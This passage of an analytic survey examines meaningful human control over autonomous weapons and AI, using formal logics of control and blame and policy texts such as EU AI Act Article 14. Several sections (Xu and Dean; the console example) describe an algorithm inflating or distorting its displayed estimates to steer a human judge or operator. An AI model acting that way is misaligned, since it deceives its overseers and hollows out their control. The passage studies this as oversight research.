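Being in the loop did not settle whether a person had control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the loop terms but define them causally. A human is *in the loop*, or has a *constitutive* role, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is *on the loop*, or has a *corrective* role, if the process produces decisions by default but she can intervene to prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

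The console's description does not determine which role the operator has, because it assumes that she always presses something. Suppose we add a third option, doing nothing. If the system cannot strike when she does nothing, her approval is a gate. If it can strike unless she objects in time, her veto is a switch. In both designs she can guarantee that no strike happens but not that one does, so the same ability formulas are true of both. The designs behave differently when she faints, or when two alerts arrive together and she has time to respond to only one.

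Someone on the loop can watch the system and intervene before a decision takes effect, review past decisions and adjust the system for the future, or set limits in advance and revise them as she sees how the system behaves. Only the first option lets her change a decision under way. Wood's commander, who fixes a weapon's area of operation beforehand, is closest to the third, provided he can revise his limits.

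Baum and Laux argue that oversight implies the corrective role. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process consciously and intervene when necessary to reduce risk substantially. Such an overseer stands outside the process's ordinary chain of causes. A person whose click is merely one of the steps the process needs can be in the loop without overseeing it, because they can approve everything without looking.

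One objection is that an operator who must approve every strike, and studies each one carefully first, is surely overseeing the weapon. Baum and Laux can reply that their account allows her to have two roles, checking and correcting as an overseer while keeping the process running as an approver. This makes the thesis partly a matter of definition, but it still has the practical consequence that making approval compulsory does not by itself provide oversight.

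Whether a switch is better than a gate depends, as it did with the veto, on whether doing nothing is tolerable. If the operator falls asleep, a gate stays shut, but a switch lets the process run. Baum and Laux claim only that a well-prepared person with a switch *may* protect people better than one who rubber-stamps at a gate. When one person has to fill both roles, they suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level, or designing the system to show her where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

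### When the advice controls the adviser's client

The accounts so far mostly model a human's influence on a machine. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) models a machine's influence on a human. An algorithm recommends a number n between 0 and 1 to a "judge", meaning any human who makes the final decision. The judge decides y = g(n, x′), where x′ is the information about the case that she uses. The algorithm has fuller information x, which determines f(x), its target for her decision.

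It has *full control* of the judge in a case x if some recommendation n makes g(n, x′) = f(x). This is possible exactly when f(x) lies within the range of decisions that she would make in response to some recommendation. Xu and Dean illustrate it with a rule based on research into how people perceive probabilities:

g(n, x′) = δn<sup>γ</sup> / (δn<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − n)<sup>γ</sup>)

Here γ determines how strongly she distorts the number, and δ, which depends on x′, determines how lenient she is. Suppose a loan manager has δ = 1 and γ = 0.5. If the algorithm reports a 0.8 chance of repayment, he acts as if it were 0.67. For him to act as if the chance were 0.8, as intended, the algorithm has to report 0.94. Control is always possible with this rule because his decision rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the recommendation does.

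The algorithm can also correct for bias, or exploit it. In another example, a judge is more lenient towards women. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a man and a woman, the algorithm recommends 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her.

Given the general form of the judge's rule, the algorithm can also infer the details from past decisions, even from a period when all its recommendations were truthful. It mainly needs a varied record that includes two cases that looked the same to the judge but received different recommendations.

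Xu and Dean assume that the judge has no private information and does not notice the manipulation. If she does notice and can work out the true estimate from the distorted one, she can return to the decision she prefers, and the algorithm then has to distort the estimate more. When both respond to each other at once, the algorithm reveals only a range that contains its preferred decision in the stable outcomes. The judge regains some independence but loses information she could have used.

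### What happens to her own contribution

Suppose the operator at the console continues whenever her screen shows at least a 0.9 probability that the target is hostile. The software's own estimate is 0.7, but it displays 0.95 and fires. She continues, and there is a strike.

Her abort button worked throughout, so ◊[o stit]¬*p* is true. She knew how to prevent the strike, and her continuing was a but-for cause of it. In stit, the system also lacked the power to force a strike, since she could have aborted. These claims describe her options correctly, but anyone who knows her rule can predict her choice, and the software can select that choice by selecting a number.

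A causal model can show this because it can include an equation for how the operator responds to the display. In Carey and Everitt's model, H is a variable with an equation, and D<sub>1</sub> can influence it. If the software regularly inflates its estimates, a display of 0.95 is weak evidence, and an operator who takes it at face value is not vigilant. Checking for vigilance therefore reveals steering that leads her to the wrong decision, but not steering that leads her to the right one, as when the algorithm corrects the loan manager's distortion.

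ResQu's measure can register both, since the human's share is zero when the system's output determines the result. But the measure also gave zero to an operator who checked and agreed with every recommendation.

Baum and Laux's taxonomy also distinguishes *complementary* from *hybrid* arrangements, independent of whether the human is a gate or a switch. In complementary arrangements, the human could in principle have reached the same judgment independently of the system. In hybrid ones, she could not, because the system's representations partly make up what she perceives or how she reasons. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with a predictive model for so long that she sees danger in the model's terms, even when she overrides it. She can still correct the model, but her corrections are less valuable because her judgment is less independent of it.

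Sterz and colleagues count this kind of influence as a threat to epistemic access. If a judge sees a high risk score first, she pays more attention to evidence that fits it. One remedy is to show the system's output only after she has formed her own view, though an operator with a ten-second window may not have time for that.

A causal model also suggests a way to test whether an operator decides independently of the machine. In a simulator, testers could change the display while keeping the target the same, then change the target while keeping the display the same. If the operator's choice changes only with the display, she is passing on the machine's decision, even though she is free to refuse it. The testers would have to include false displays, because if the display were always right, they couldn't tell whether she was following the display or the target.

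## What kind of control responsibility needs

An inquiry may blame an operator for a strike even if the operator merely passed on the machine's decisions. Whether that is fair depends on how control relates to responsibility. Many people want human control over weapons mainly so that somebody is responsible for what the weapons do.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a well-known version of this argument in 2007. As Veluwenkamp (2022) presents it, a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon kills unjustly, neither its designers and programmers, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine itself can fairly do so. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons. People who ask for meaningful human control often share his worry about a *responsibility gap*, a harmful outcome for which no agent meets the conditions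 of responsibility. But they hope to design systems that avoid this gap by giving some human enough control to answer for what the weapon does. Veluwenkamp builds this aim into his definition. He proposes that a system is under someone's meaningful control if she has the kind of control over it that makes her morally responsible.

On the usual view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control to prevent it. This view rests on the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which holds that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 to attack it.

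### A missed chance to prevent

Naumov and Tao's *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) turns the principle into a definition. A coalition C is *blamable* for φ, written B<sub>C</sub>φ, when φ is true and C had a joint action that would have prevented φ whatever anyone else did. In coalition logic, this means that φ is true now and [C]¬φ was true just before.

Their example is a real case from California, where a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his cousin with a gun that their grandfather had not locked away. Leaving the gun out did not guarantee a death, so in stit terms the grandfather did not see to it that she died. But locking it away would have guaranteed that she lived, so he is blamable.

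When the operator at the console continues and the system fires, both are blamable for the strike, since either could have prevented it.

Under the logic's axioms, if φ can happen only when ψ does, anyone blamable in this sense for ψ is also blamable for φ whenever φ happens. The operator is blamable for the strike, so if the strike hits a school bus, she is blamable for that too, even if she had no idea a bus was there.

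The definition also treats a necessary condition as sufficient. Under the principle, people are responsible *only if* they could have done otherwise, which leaves room for further conditions. Naumov and Tao add none, not even that φ is bad. "Blamable" therefore means little more than that the operator could have prevented φ and didn't, so she is just as "blamable" for shooting down a rocket that would have hit a town.

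### Blame and knowledge

Ignorance often excuses people, and *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2020) revises the definition to allow for this. In one of its examples, a truck's brakes have failed as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car on the other road can avoid a collision by speeding up or slowing down, but the right choice depends on the truck's speed, which she doesn't know. She guesses wrong. She is not blamable for the collision because she didn't know how to prevent it, whereas a self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would be.

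Under the new definition, coalition C is blamable for φ when three conditions hold:

- φ is true.
- C had a joint action that would have prevented φ in every situation that C could not tell apart from the actual one.
- No smaller coalition within C had such an action.

The middle condition amounts to knowing how to prevent φ. The operator at the hidden-mode console didn't know how, so Naumov and Tao would call her *responsible* but not blamable for a strike. If she pressed left and saw a strike, she can now work out that the right button would have prevented it. They count this as *regret*, which requires her to know that φ happened and to have learned how she could have prevented it.

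The last condition excludes bystanders. Without it, adding the cook to a blamable coalition would produce another blamable coalition. The definition uses distributed knowledge, so a coalition can be blamable for failing to use information that no single member had. The technician who can see the mode light and the operator who has the buttons are therefore blamable as a pair, though this is fair only if they had some way to communicate.

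It also gives an odd result when the harm comes from not striking. Suppose the system fires at an incoming rocket, the operator aborts, and the rocket gets through. Neither agent alone could have guaranteed a strike, so the operator is not blamable by herself. The blamable coalition is the pair, even though the system fired as it should have.

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, point out that philosophers use "responsibility gap" for two different problems. In the first, the agent that acted is not a moral agent, as with a small child, an animal or perhaps a machine. In the second, which Naumov and Tao study, a group's procedure produces an outcome for which no single member is responsible.

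In this model, a decision is a tree. At each node, the agents choose simultaneously, and their choices determine the next node, until the process ends in Yes or No. An agent is *responsible* for the result if, at some node on the path to that result, she had a strategy that guaranteed the opposite result. A procedure is *gap-free* if every possible ending has at least one responsible agent.

One example is the launch of American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise it, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each of them could have prevented it. But suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the President does nothing. Nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because the President could not guarantee that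 both officers would turn their keys.

An agent is a *dictator* at a node if, whatever others do, she can guarantee Yes from there and can also guarantee No. This is the stronger kind of two-way control. A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every path through it passes a node where some agent is a dictator. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

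A dictator closes the gap because she could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened. Nothing less than a dictator is enough. If nobody on a path without one can ever guarantee a result, nobody is responsible for how it ends. Otherwise, there is a first node where somebody, say Ann, can guarantee a result, say Yes. She can't also guarantee No, because she is not a dictator, and nobody else can, because two agents cannot hold opposing guarantees. If she now plays for Yes, events may unfold so that she never gains the power to guarantee No. The process then ends in Yes, and at no point could anyone have guaranteed No.

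The next table applies the definitions to four consoles.

| Console | Responsible for a strike | Responsible for the absence of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, original buttons | The operator and the system | Nobody |
| Two operators, both must consent | Both operators and the system | Nobody |
| Two operators, either's consent is enough | The system only | Nobody |
| One operator with a manual launch button added | The operator | The operator |

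Only the console with the launch button leaves no responsibility gap. The console where consent from either operator is enough is the most worrying, because each operator can say that the other might have allowed the strike anyway. If the machine is not a moral agent, nobody is responsible for a strike that both operators approved.

The argument about Ann also holds if only humans count as responsible. Every result then has a responsible human exactly when, on every path, there is a point at which some human can guarantee a strike and can also guarantee that there is none. At that point, the machine can neither force nor prevent a strike. A procedure that requires both the human and the machine to agree to a strike, with neither able to overrule the other, therefore always allows some result for which no human is responsible.

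This is less drastic than it sounds, because the dictator may hold her power briefly and then give it away. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by paper ballot. No committee member is responsible for the committee's decision, but the dean is, because she could have decided the opposite. Likewise, suppose a commander can call off an attack or carry it out by other means, but releases an autonomous weapon instead. He is responsible for whatever the weapon does, though he can't control it after the release. But this is a thin kind of responsibility, because the dean can have it without any idea how the committee will vote.

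A dictator is needed largely because failures to strike are also treated as outcomes that require a responsible human. If a policy requires a responsible human only for strikes, it is enough that some human had a veto at some point before each strike, and the original console meets that condition. Like the veto requirement, this policy seems adequate only when holding fire is always tolerable.

This result does not take into account what agents know. Suppose the operator has two unlabelled buttons, one that always launches and one that always aborts. She is a dictator, so the console is gap-free. But she doesn't know which button is which, so it would be unfair to blame her for either result. Naumov and Tao therefore also define an epistemic version, in which a responsible agent must have known her strategy. There is no epistemic gap if, on every path, someone at some point knows how to guarantee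 each result. The converse is false. If there is no epistemic gap, it follows only that, on every path, someone at some point knows how to guarantee one result and has the power to guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing how. This weaker condition does not rule out epistemic gaps.

The theorem also holds only when there are two possible results. Suppose the weapon can hit target A, hit target B or hold fire. The operator can either abort or order a strike, but the system picks the target. She can prevent each of the three results, so she is responsible whichever occurs, although she can't guarantee a strike on A. A design can therefore leave the choice of target to the machine without creating a gap in this sense, but this doesn't settle whether she *should* have to answer for the machine's choice of A.

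### The duty to warn

The technician who can see the mode light has no button, so he could not have stopped the strike alone. He might still deserve blame for not telling the operator which button to press. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, write B<sub>C</sub><sup>D</sup>φ when φ is true and coalition C knew how coalition D could have prevented it, meaning that D had a joint action that would have prevented φ in every situation C could not distinguish from the actual one. When C and D are the same, this is ordinary epistemic blame without the condition that the coalition be minimal.

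The idea comes from a 1969 murder in Berkeley. Prosenjit Poddar told a doctor at the university's clinic that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her less than two months later. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model, her parents had a way to prevent her death, which was to take her away in the right month, but they did not know which month that was. The university knew the month but could not take her away. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may include a warning.

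B<sub>t</sub><sup>o</sup>*p* is true of the technician *t* at the console after any strike, because he knew which button would have aborted it. The same formula can also apply to parties involved earlier. If a manufacturer knows that the abort link fails whenever a certain radio is on, it knows how operators could prevent strikes that they currently cannot stop.

However, the formula doesn't require that C could have warned D, so the technician is blamable under it even when the telephone is out. A usable rule would also require that he had a way to warn the operator in time and reason to think the operator didn't already know.

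### A strike that the operator could not have prevented

All these definitions require that someone could have prevented the outcome. Frankfurt challenges that premise with an example. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will make him do it if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

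A *Frankfurt case* is easy to construct for an operator at a console. Someone has secretly modified the interceptor so that, if the operator reaches for the abort button, the software locks the console and fires. The operator knows that the target is a school bus and wants it hit. She goes ahead without reaching for the button, and the system fires in the ordinary way. Naumov and Tao's definitions make her neither blamable nor responsible for the strike because she could not have prevented it, but almost anyone would blame her.

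Defenders of the principle can say that she still had an alternative, since she could have reached for the abort button. On this view, she is to blame for continuing and for trying to kill the passengers, but not for their deaths. This position is coherent, and the law does punish attempts. But it seems strange that a secret modification that played no part in what happened should relieve her of responsibility for the deaths.

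David Widerker and others have developed another reply, which concerns how the software could predict her decision. If some earlier sign makes her decision inevitable, people who think responsibility is incompatible with determinism will not agree that she is responsible. If the sign is not conclusive, she could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers have answered with more elaborate cases, and the dispute continues.

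If Frankfurt is right, people can be responsible for strikes they could not have stopped, so the need for someone to blame does not by itself justify giving anyone an abort button. The better argument for the button is that it can stop a wrongful strike.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) offer an account of responsibility that is compatible with Frankfurt cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that, on this account, a person is responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it. This means that the mechanism that led to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be her own.

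To test for responsiveness, one keeps the actual mechanism fixed and varies the reasons. The operator who hit the bus pressed *continue* after ordinary deliberation. If she had learned that her son was on board, the same deliberation would presumably have led her to reach for the abort button. The lock would have stopped her, but it is not part of the mechanism that produced her choice, so she has guidance control over continuing. Fischer and Ravizza extend the idea to consequences by likewise setting aside backups that never came into play, so she can be responsible for the strike as well.

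Someone with severe agoraphobia may fail the test. He might see a person in the street whom he could easily rescue, agree that he ought to go out, and still be unable to. Strong drugs and some brain injuries can have the same effect.

A mechanism is a person's own if she has *taken responsibility* for it. To do this, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of this, and she must base these views on her evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because she knowingly chose to rely on the coin. By contrast, a brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but through a mechanism that isn't her own.

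### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were mostly thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines and, if necessary, several people. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** replaces responsiveness. It requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. The system must detect any children at the target and must not report children who aren't there. Its behaviour must also change if the commander's reasons change, for instance because the supposed children turn out to be armed men.

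Good results alone do not establish tracking. In one example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without mistakes, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. In a causal model, tracking concerns what the system would do under interventions on the morally relevant facts, and a record of past successes may include none of the cases that would reveal a failure.

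**Tracing** replaces ownership. It requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group understands one part, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap because no one person understands both.

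A weapon can pass both the tracking and tracing tests even when nobody can intervene. In an example from Wood, an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this could release it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out, and where there is no building work. If he also accepts that he will have to answer for the result, the weapon passes the tracing test. It plausibly passes the tracking test too, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers to arrange the surroundings so that a machine doesn't meet situations it can't handle. They suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. But they doubt that present-day commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough, and they reject the idea that following official targeting procedures is sufficient.

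An operator may also fail both tests even though she can stop every strike and knows how to. Suppose the weapon's software responds to engine heat, whether it comes from a tank or a school bus. The operator doesn't know this, sees no image of the target, and believes the manufacturer is responsible for any mistakes. The operator and software together do not respond to the difference between a tank and a bus. If nobody further up the chain has the understanding she lacks, nothing the weapon does can be traced to anyone.

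### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must track, as long as the reasons are human and relevant. In one of their cases, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They judge that both conditions for meaningful human control hold, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

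Veluwenkamp objects that "reasons" is ambiguous. A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Engineers working on driverless cars have usually taken "reasons" to mean the driver's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the theory of guidance control is about normative reasons. An addict acts on motivating reasons but lacks control because she can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug.

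But if tracking concerns normative reasons, it may not help to identify who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, so any reason for the operator is equally a reason for the designer. If that is right, an inquiry could not work out whom to hold responsible from the reasons the weapon tracked.

Veluwenkamp considers three solutions. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would rule out a popular family of moral theories. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but the theories of responsibility that inspired the account would then no longer support it. The third, which he prefers, is to let tracing alone determine who is responsible and keep tracking as a requirement that the system respond to the right reasons and facts.

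This seems the best of the three, but it implies that tracking is not necessary for responsibility. The commander's unlawful attack no longer satisfies tracking, because the weapon does not respond to the strongest reasons, yet he is plainly to blame for it. Tracking becomes a standard for how a weapon should behave, and a machine could meet it without anyone directing it.

### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Veluwenkamp accept something close to that conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because some harms that machines cause are nobody's fault, and designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think people should worry instead about *control gaps*. An autonomous machine has causal control over what it does, and it ought to use that control as well as an agent with guidance control would,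 so that the risk it poses is morally acceptable. There is a control gap when it falls short of this standard.

On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account, an interceptor that mistakes buses for tanks has a control gap even if a fully blamable operator sits at the console. There may be no gap if the interceptor distinguishes targets as well as a conscientious soldier, even if nobody can stop it. They are right that finding someone to blame doesn't make a weapon safe. But a better machine can close a control gap without a human, so their proposal changes what people were demanding and won't satisfy someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies.

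### Can anyone measure tracking?

Wood rejects the tracking condition for tools in general. He points out that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, and that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though with criminal negligence. He argues that the control that matters is in the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon follows, rather than in the "firing loop", where the weapon follows them.

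Wood may disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than it appears. He asks whether the weapon by itself responds to reasons, whereas their condition applies to the weapon together with the people who deploy it. Following his advice about bulldozers makes that combination more responsive to reasons. They still disagree about the person who negligently fires into the air. Wood thinks she has meaningful control and misuses it, but on the tracking account her control was never meaningful.

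Engineers have had more success with tracing than with tracking. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. For tracking, researchers have a *proximity scale*, which sorts reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour, from *proximal* ones, such as a driver's intention to turn right, to *distal* ones, such as society's traffic norms. The scale does not measure how well the system responds to those reasons.

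One could measure how well a system responds to moral reasons by changing one morally relevant fact at a time in a simulator and recording how often the system changes its behaviour as it should. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, how much each matters and how often the system may get them wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their condition for meaningful human control requires such moral judgments, and that people who agree on the definition may disagree about a particular weapon. An inspector could still use the score, as long as the list of facts is public.

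### Belief, intention and obligation

Other formal accounts include more features of ordinary blame. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) make blame a matter of degree and base it on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the operator thinks that the system will fire with probability 0.8 and that *abort* always works. By her estimate, continuing raises the chance of a strike from 0 to 0.8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce this figure if aborting would have been costly, multiplying it by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra expected cost of aborting and N determines how much a given cost excuses. If c is 5 and N is 20, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.6. At the hidden-mode console, if she thinks both modes are equally likely, neither button lowers her estimate of the chance of a strike, so the degree is 0. This agrees with Naumov and Tao's epistemic definition.

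They also say that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if she would have had no reason to prefer her action had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. For example, an operator continues in order to destroy a rocket, knowing that the debris may kill a farmer. She intends the rocket's destruction, because she would have no reason to continue if it were certain to blow up anyway. But she would still continue if the farmer were certain to die anyway, so she does not intend his death.

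On this account, the degree of blameworthiness doesn't depend on what actually happens. The operator who continues is blameworthy to degree 0.6 even if the system then holds fire. For responsibility, Sander Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* requires both that the action caused the outcome and that the agent was in some way aware of the action's possible moral consequences, so the operator can't be responsible for a strike if the system holds fire.

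Ramírez Abarca uses stit logic to separate the components of responsibility. An agent may bring about an outcome or let it happen, knowingly or not, and intentionally or not. Whether she deserves blame or praise also depends on what she ought to have done. Naumov and Tao's definitions leave out obligation, which is why the operator counts as "blamable" for shooting down a rocket. She knowingly let the strike go ahead and wanted it to succeed, but she had no obligation to prevent it.

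## What policy texts require, and which definitions capture it

The law partly determines what an operator, a commander or a manufacturer ought to do about a machine. Legal texts rarely define control, but several list things that a human must be able to do or understand. We can compare each item with the formal definitions to see what they capture and what they leave out.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems, including some that courts and schools use and some safety components of products. The Act exempts systems made only for military use, so it wouldn't apply to the interceptor. But Article 14 gives an unusually specific list of requirements for human oversight, and they would also make sense for the operator at the interceptor's console.

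Under Article 14(4), whoever supplies a high-risk system (the *provider*) must ensure that the people who oversee it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a machine's output
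- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so nobody has to comply with them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

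The word "enabled" applies to the whole list. Every clause concerns what the overseer *can* do, so a provider could comply even if the overseer never looked at the screen. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has only light duties. It must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it when certain risks arise, but nothing clearly obliges it to put the provider's oversight measures into practice.

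### The weapons texts

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. A Group of Governmental Experts worked for three years on elements of a possible new instrument and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

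According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened it. The final text omits ethical considerations and weapon design and development, and it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas earlier versions covered all international law.

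The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had defended the fuller draft. Its working paper for the session (ICRC, 2026) drew attention to a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC saw the paragraph on predictability as part of the same protection against indiscriminate attacks. Losing that paragraph makes testing harder, because an inspector can measure how accurately trained users predict what a weapon will do, but "control and judgment" alone does not specify what to measure.

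In November 2026, a review conference of the treaty gave the experts two more years. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that they will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) has also proposed limiting their targets to military objectives "by nature", which include a tank but not a bridge that an army is using.

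Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A revision in January 2023 kept that phrase. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* explains that, under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended must also end the engagement or request further human input.

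### The clauses and their formulas

The table gives the nearest formal notion for each clause and applies it to the console where possible. *Cmd* is a commander who releases a weapon, and *excess* means an effect beyond the lawful limits.

| Clause | Nearest notion | Formula | What the formula omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (a): understand and monitor | Ability to find out | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*fault* → ⟨⟨o⟩⟩F K<sub>o</sub>*fault*) | How soon she finds out, and whether she understands the fault |
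| AI Act (b): automation bias | None | None | The whole clause |
| AI Act (c): interpret the output | Knowledge | K<sub>o</sub>(*red light* ↔ *classed as hostile*) | Whether the classification is right |
| AI Act (d): override | Know-how with a deadline | ◊K<sub>o</sub>[o stit]¬*p*, or ⟨⟨o⟩⟩(¬*closed* U *overridden*) with a uniform strategy | Whether she can tell when to override |
| AI Act (e): stop | A stop button that always works | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨o⟩⟩X(*halted* ∧ *safe*) | What counts as safe, and whether she presses it |
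| UN report: control and judgment | Several | [o]¬*p*, or *f* → controls(o, *p*) | Which human, which outcome, and all of "judgment" |
| Draft UN report: effects anticipated and limited | Knowing what one guarantees | K<sub>cmd</sub>[cmd stit]G¬*excess* | Degrees of certainty, and what the law counts as excess |
| ICRC: no direct targeting of people | Restriction on the system's choices | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬*person targeted* | Harm to people near a lawful target |
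| US directive: end or ask | Restriction on the system's choices | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(*off plan* → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X(*ended* ∨ *asked*)) | Whether the weapon can tell that it is off plan |
| US directive: appropriate judgment | None | None | The whole clause |

Because it says "enabled", clause (a) requires that the operator be able to acquire knowledge, not that they already have it. The F in the formula sets no time limit, so an operator who could discover a fault a week after the strike would satisfy the formula, which is plainly not what the clause is for. A usable version would replace F with a time limit in seconds, but Article 14 doesn't specify one.

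Clause (d) joins its powers with "or". If any one of them is enough, a weapon with an arming key would comply, because its operator can decide not to turn the key, even though she can do nothing once she has turned it. Clause (e) would rule that weapon out. The powers in (d) also differ in kind, since an operator can override a decision to fire but nobody can reverse a strike.

The stop clause has the most natural formula, but it leaves parts of that formula unspecified. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that legal provisions on stopping AI systems rarely specify who may stop the system, when, what counts as a safe state, how to deal with a system that resists, and who answers for it if nobody acts in time. To apply the formula, someone has to decide who *o* is, whether the outer G covers every moment, and which states are *safe*. The formula covers resistance only if the modeller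 has listed it among the system's actions. The fifth question, about who answers for a failure to act, needs a theory of responsibility.

A stop button can also meet the formula without saving anyone. In one of Perez's cases, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Every rider near the button could have stopped the escalator, and those who had noticed it presumably knew how.

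"Automation bias" and "appropriate judgment" have no formula. K<sub>o</sub>*biased* would mean that the operator knows she tends to rely on the machine too much, but she could know this and still follow its recommendations. Logics of knowledge also cannot represent the false belief of an operator who trusts a wrong output.

### The operator who approves by reflex

The United States gave the example of an operator who approves strikes by reflex to illustrate control without judgment. To test the table against this case, suppose she has the best possible console. Both buttons are labeled and always work, the screen shows a clear image of each target, and she has twelve seconds to respond. Whenever the software recommends a strike, she presses *continue* within a second, without looking at the image.

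The operator satisfies nearly every formula that applies to her. She can guarantee that there is no strike, and she knows which button to press to prevent one. Whenever the system fires, it is up to her whether there is a strike. She can respond before the window closes. If K<sub>o</sub> stands for what follows from the information in front of her, she even counts as knowing whether the target is a tank or a school bus, because the image shows it.

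The formulas miss that her choice doesn't depend on the target. A causal model can express this. Let R be the software's recommendation, T the target in the image, and H her choice, with H = g(R, T). For the reflexive operator, T makes no difference:

g(*strike*, *tank*) = g(*strike*, *bus*) = *continue*

A careful operator has g(*strike*, *tank*) = *continue* but g(*strike*, *bus*) = *abort*. She and the reflexive operator behave differently only when the software recommends striking a bus, so telling them apart may require the simulator test with false displays. The reflexive operator also fails Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition if a bus appears on her screen, but she satisfies it on a night when every target is a tank.

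This kind of dependence is probably the best formal substitute for judgment, and the same simulator can measure automation bias. But dependence is not sufficient, because an operator who aborts whenever a vehicle is yellow will pass the test with the bus but allow a strike on a white ambulance. Testing whether judgment is *appropriate* also requires an agreed list of relevant facts, as measuring tracking did. An operator may also behave better in a simulator, where she expects tricks, than in the fifth hour of a night shift.

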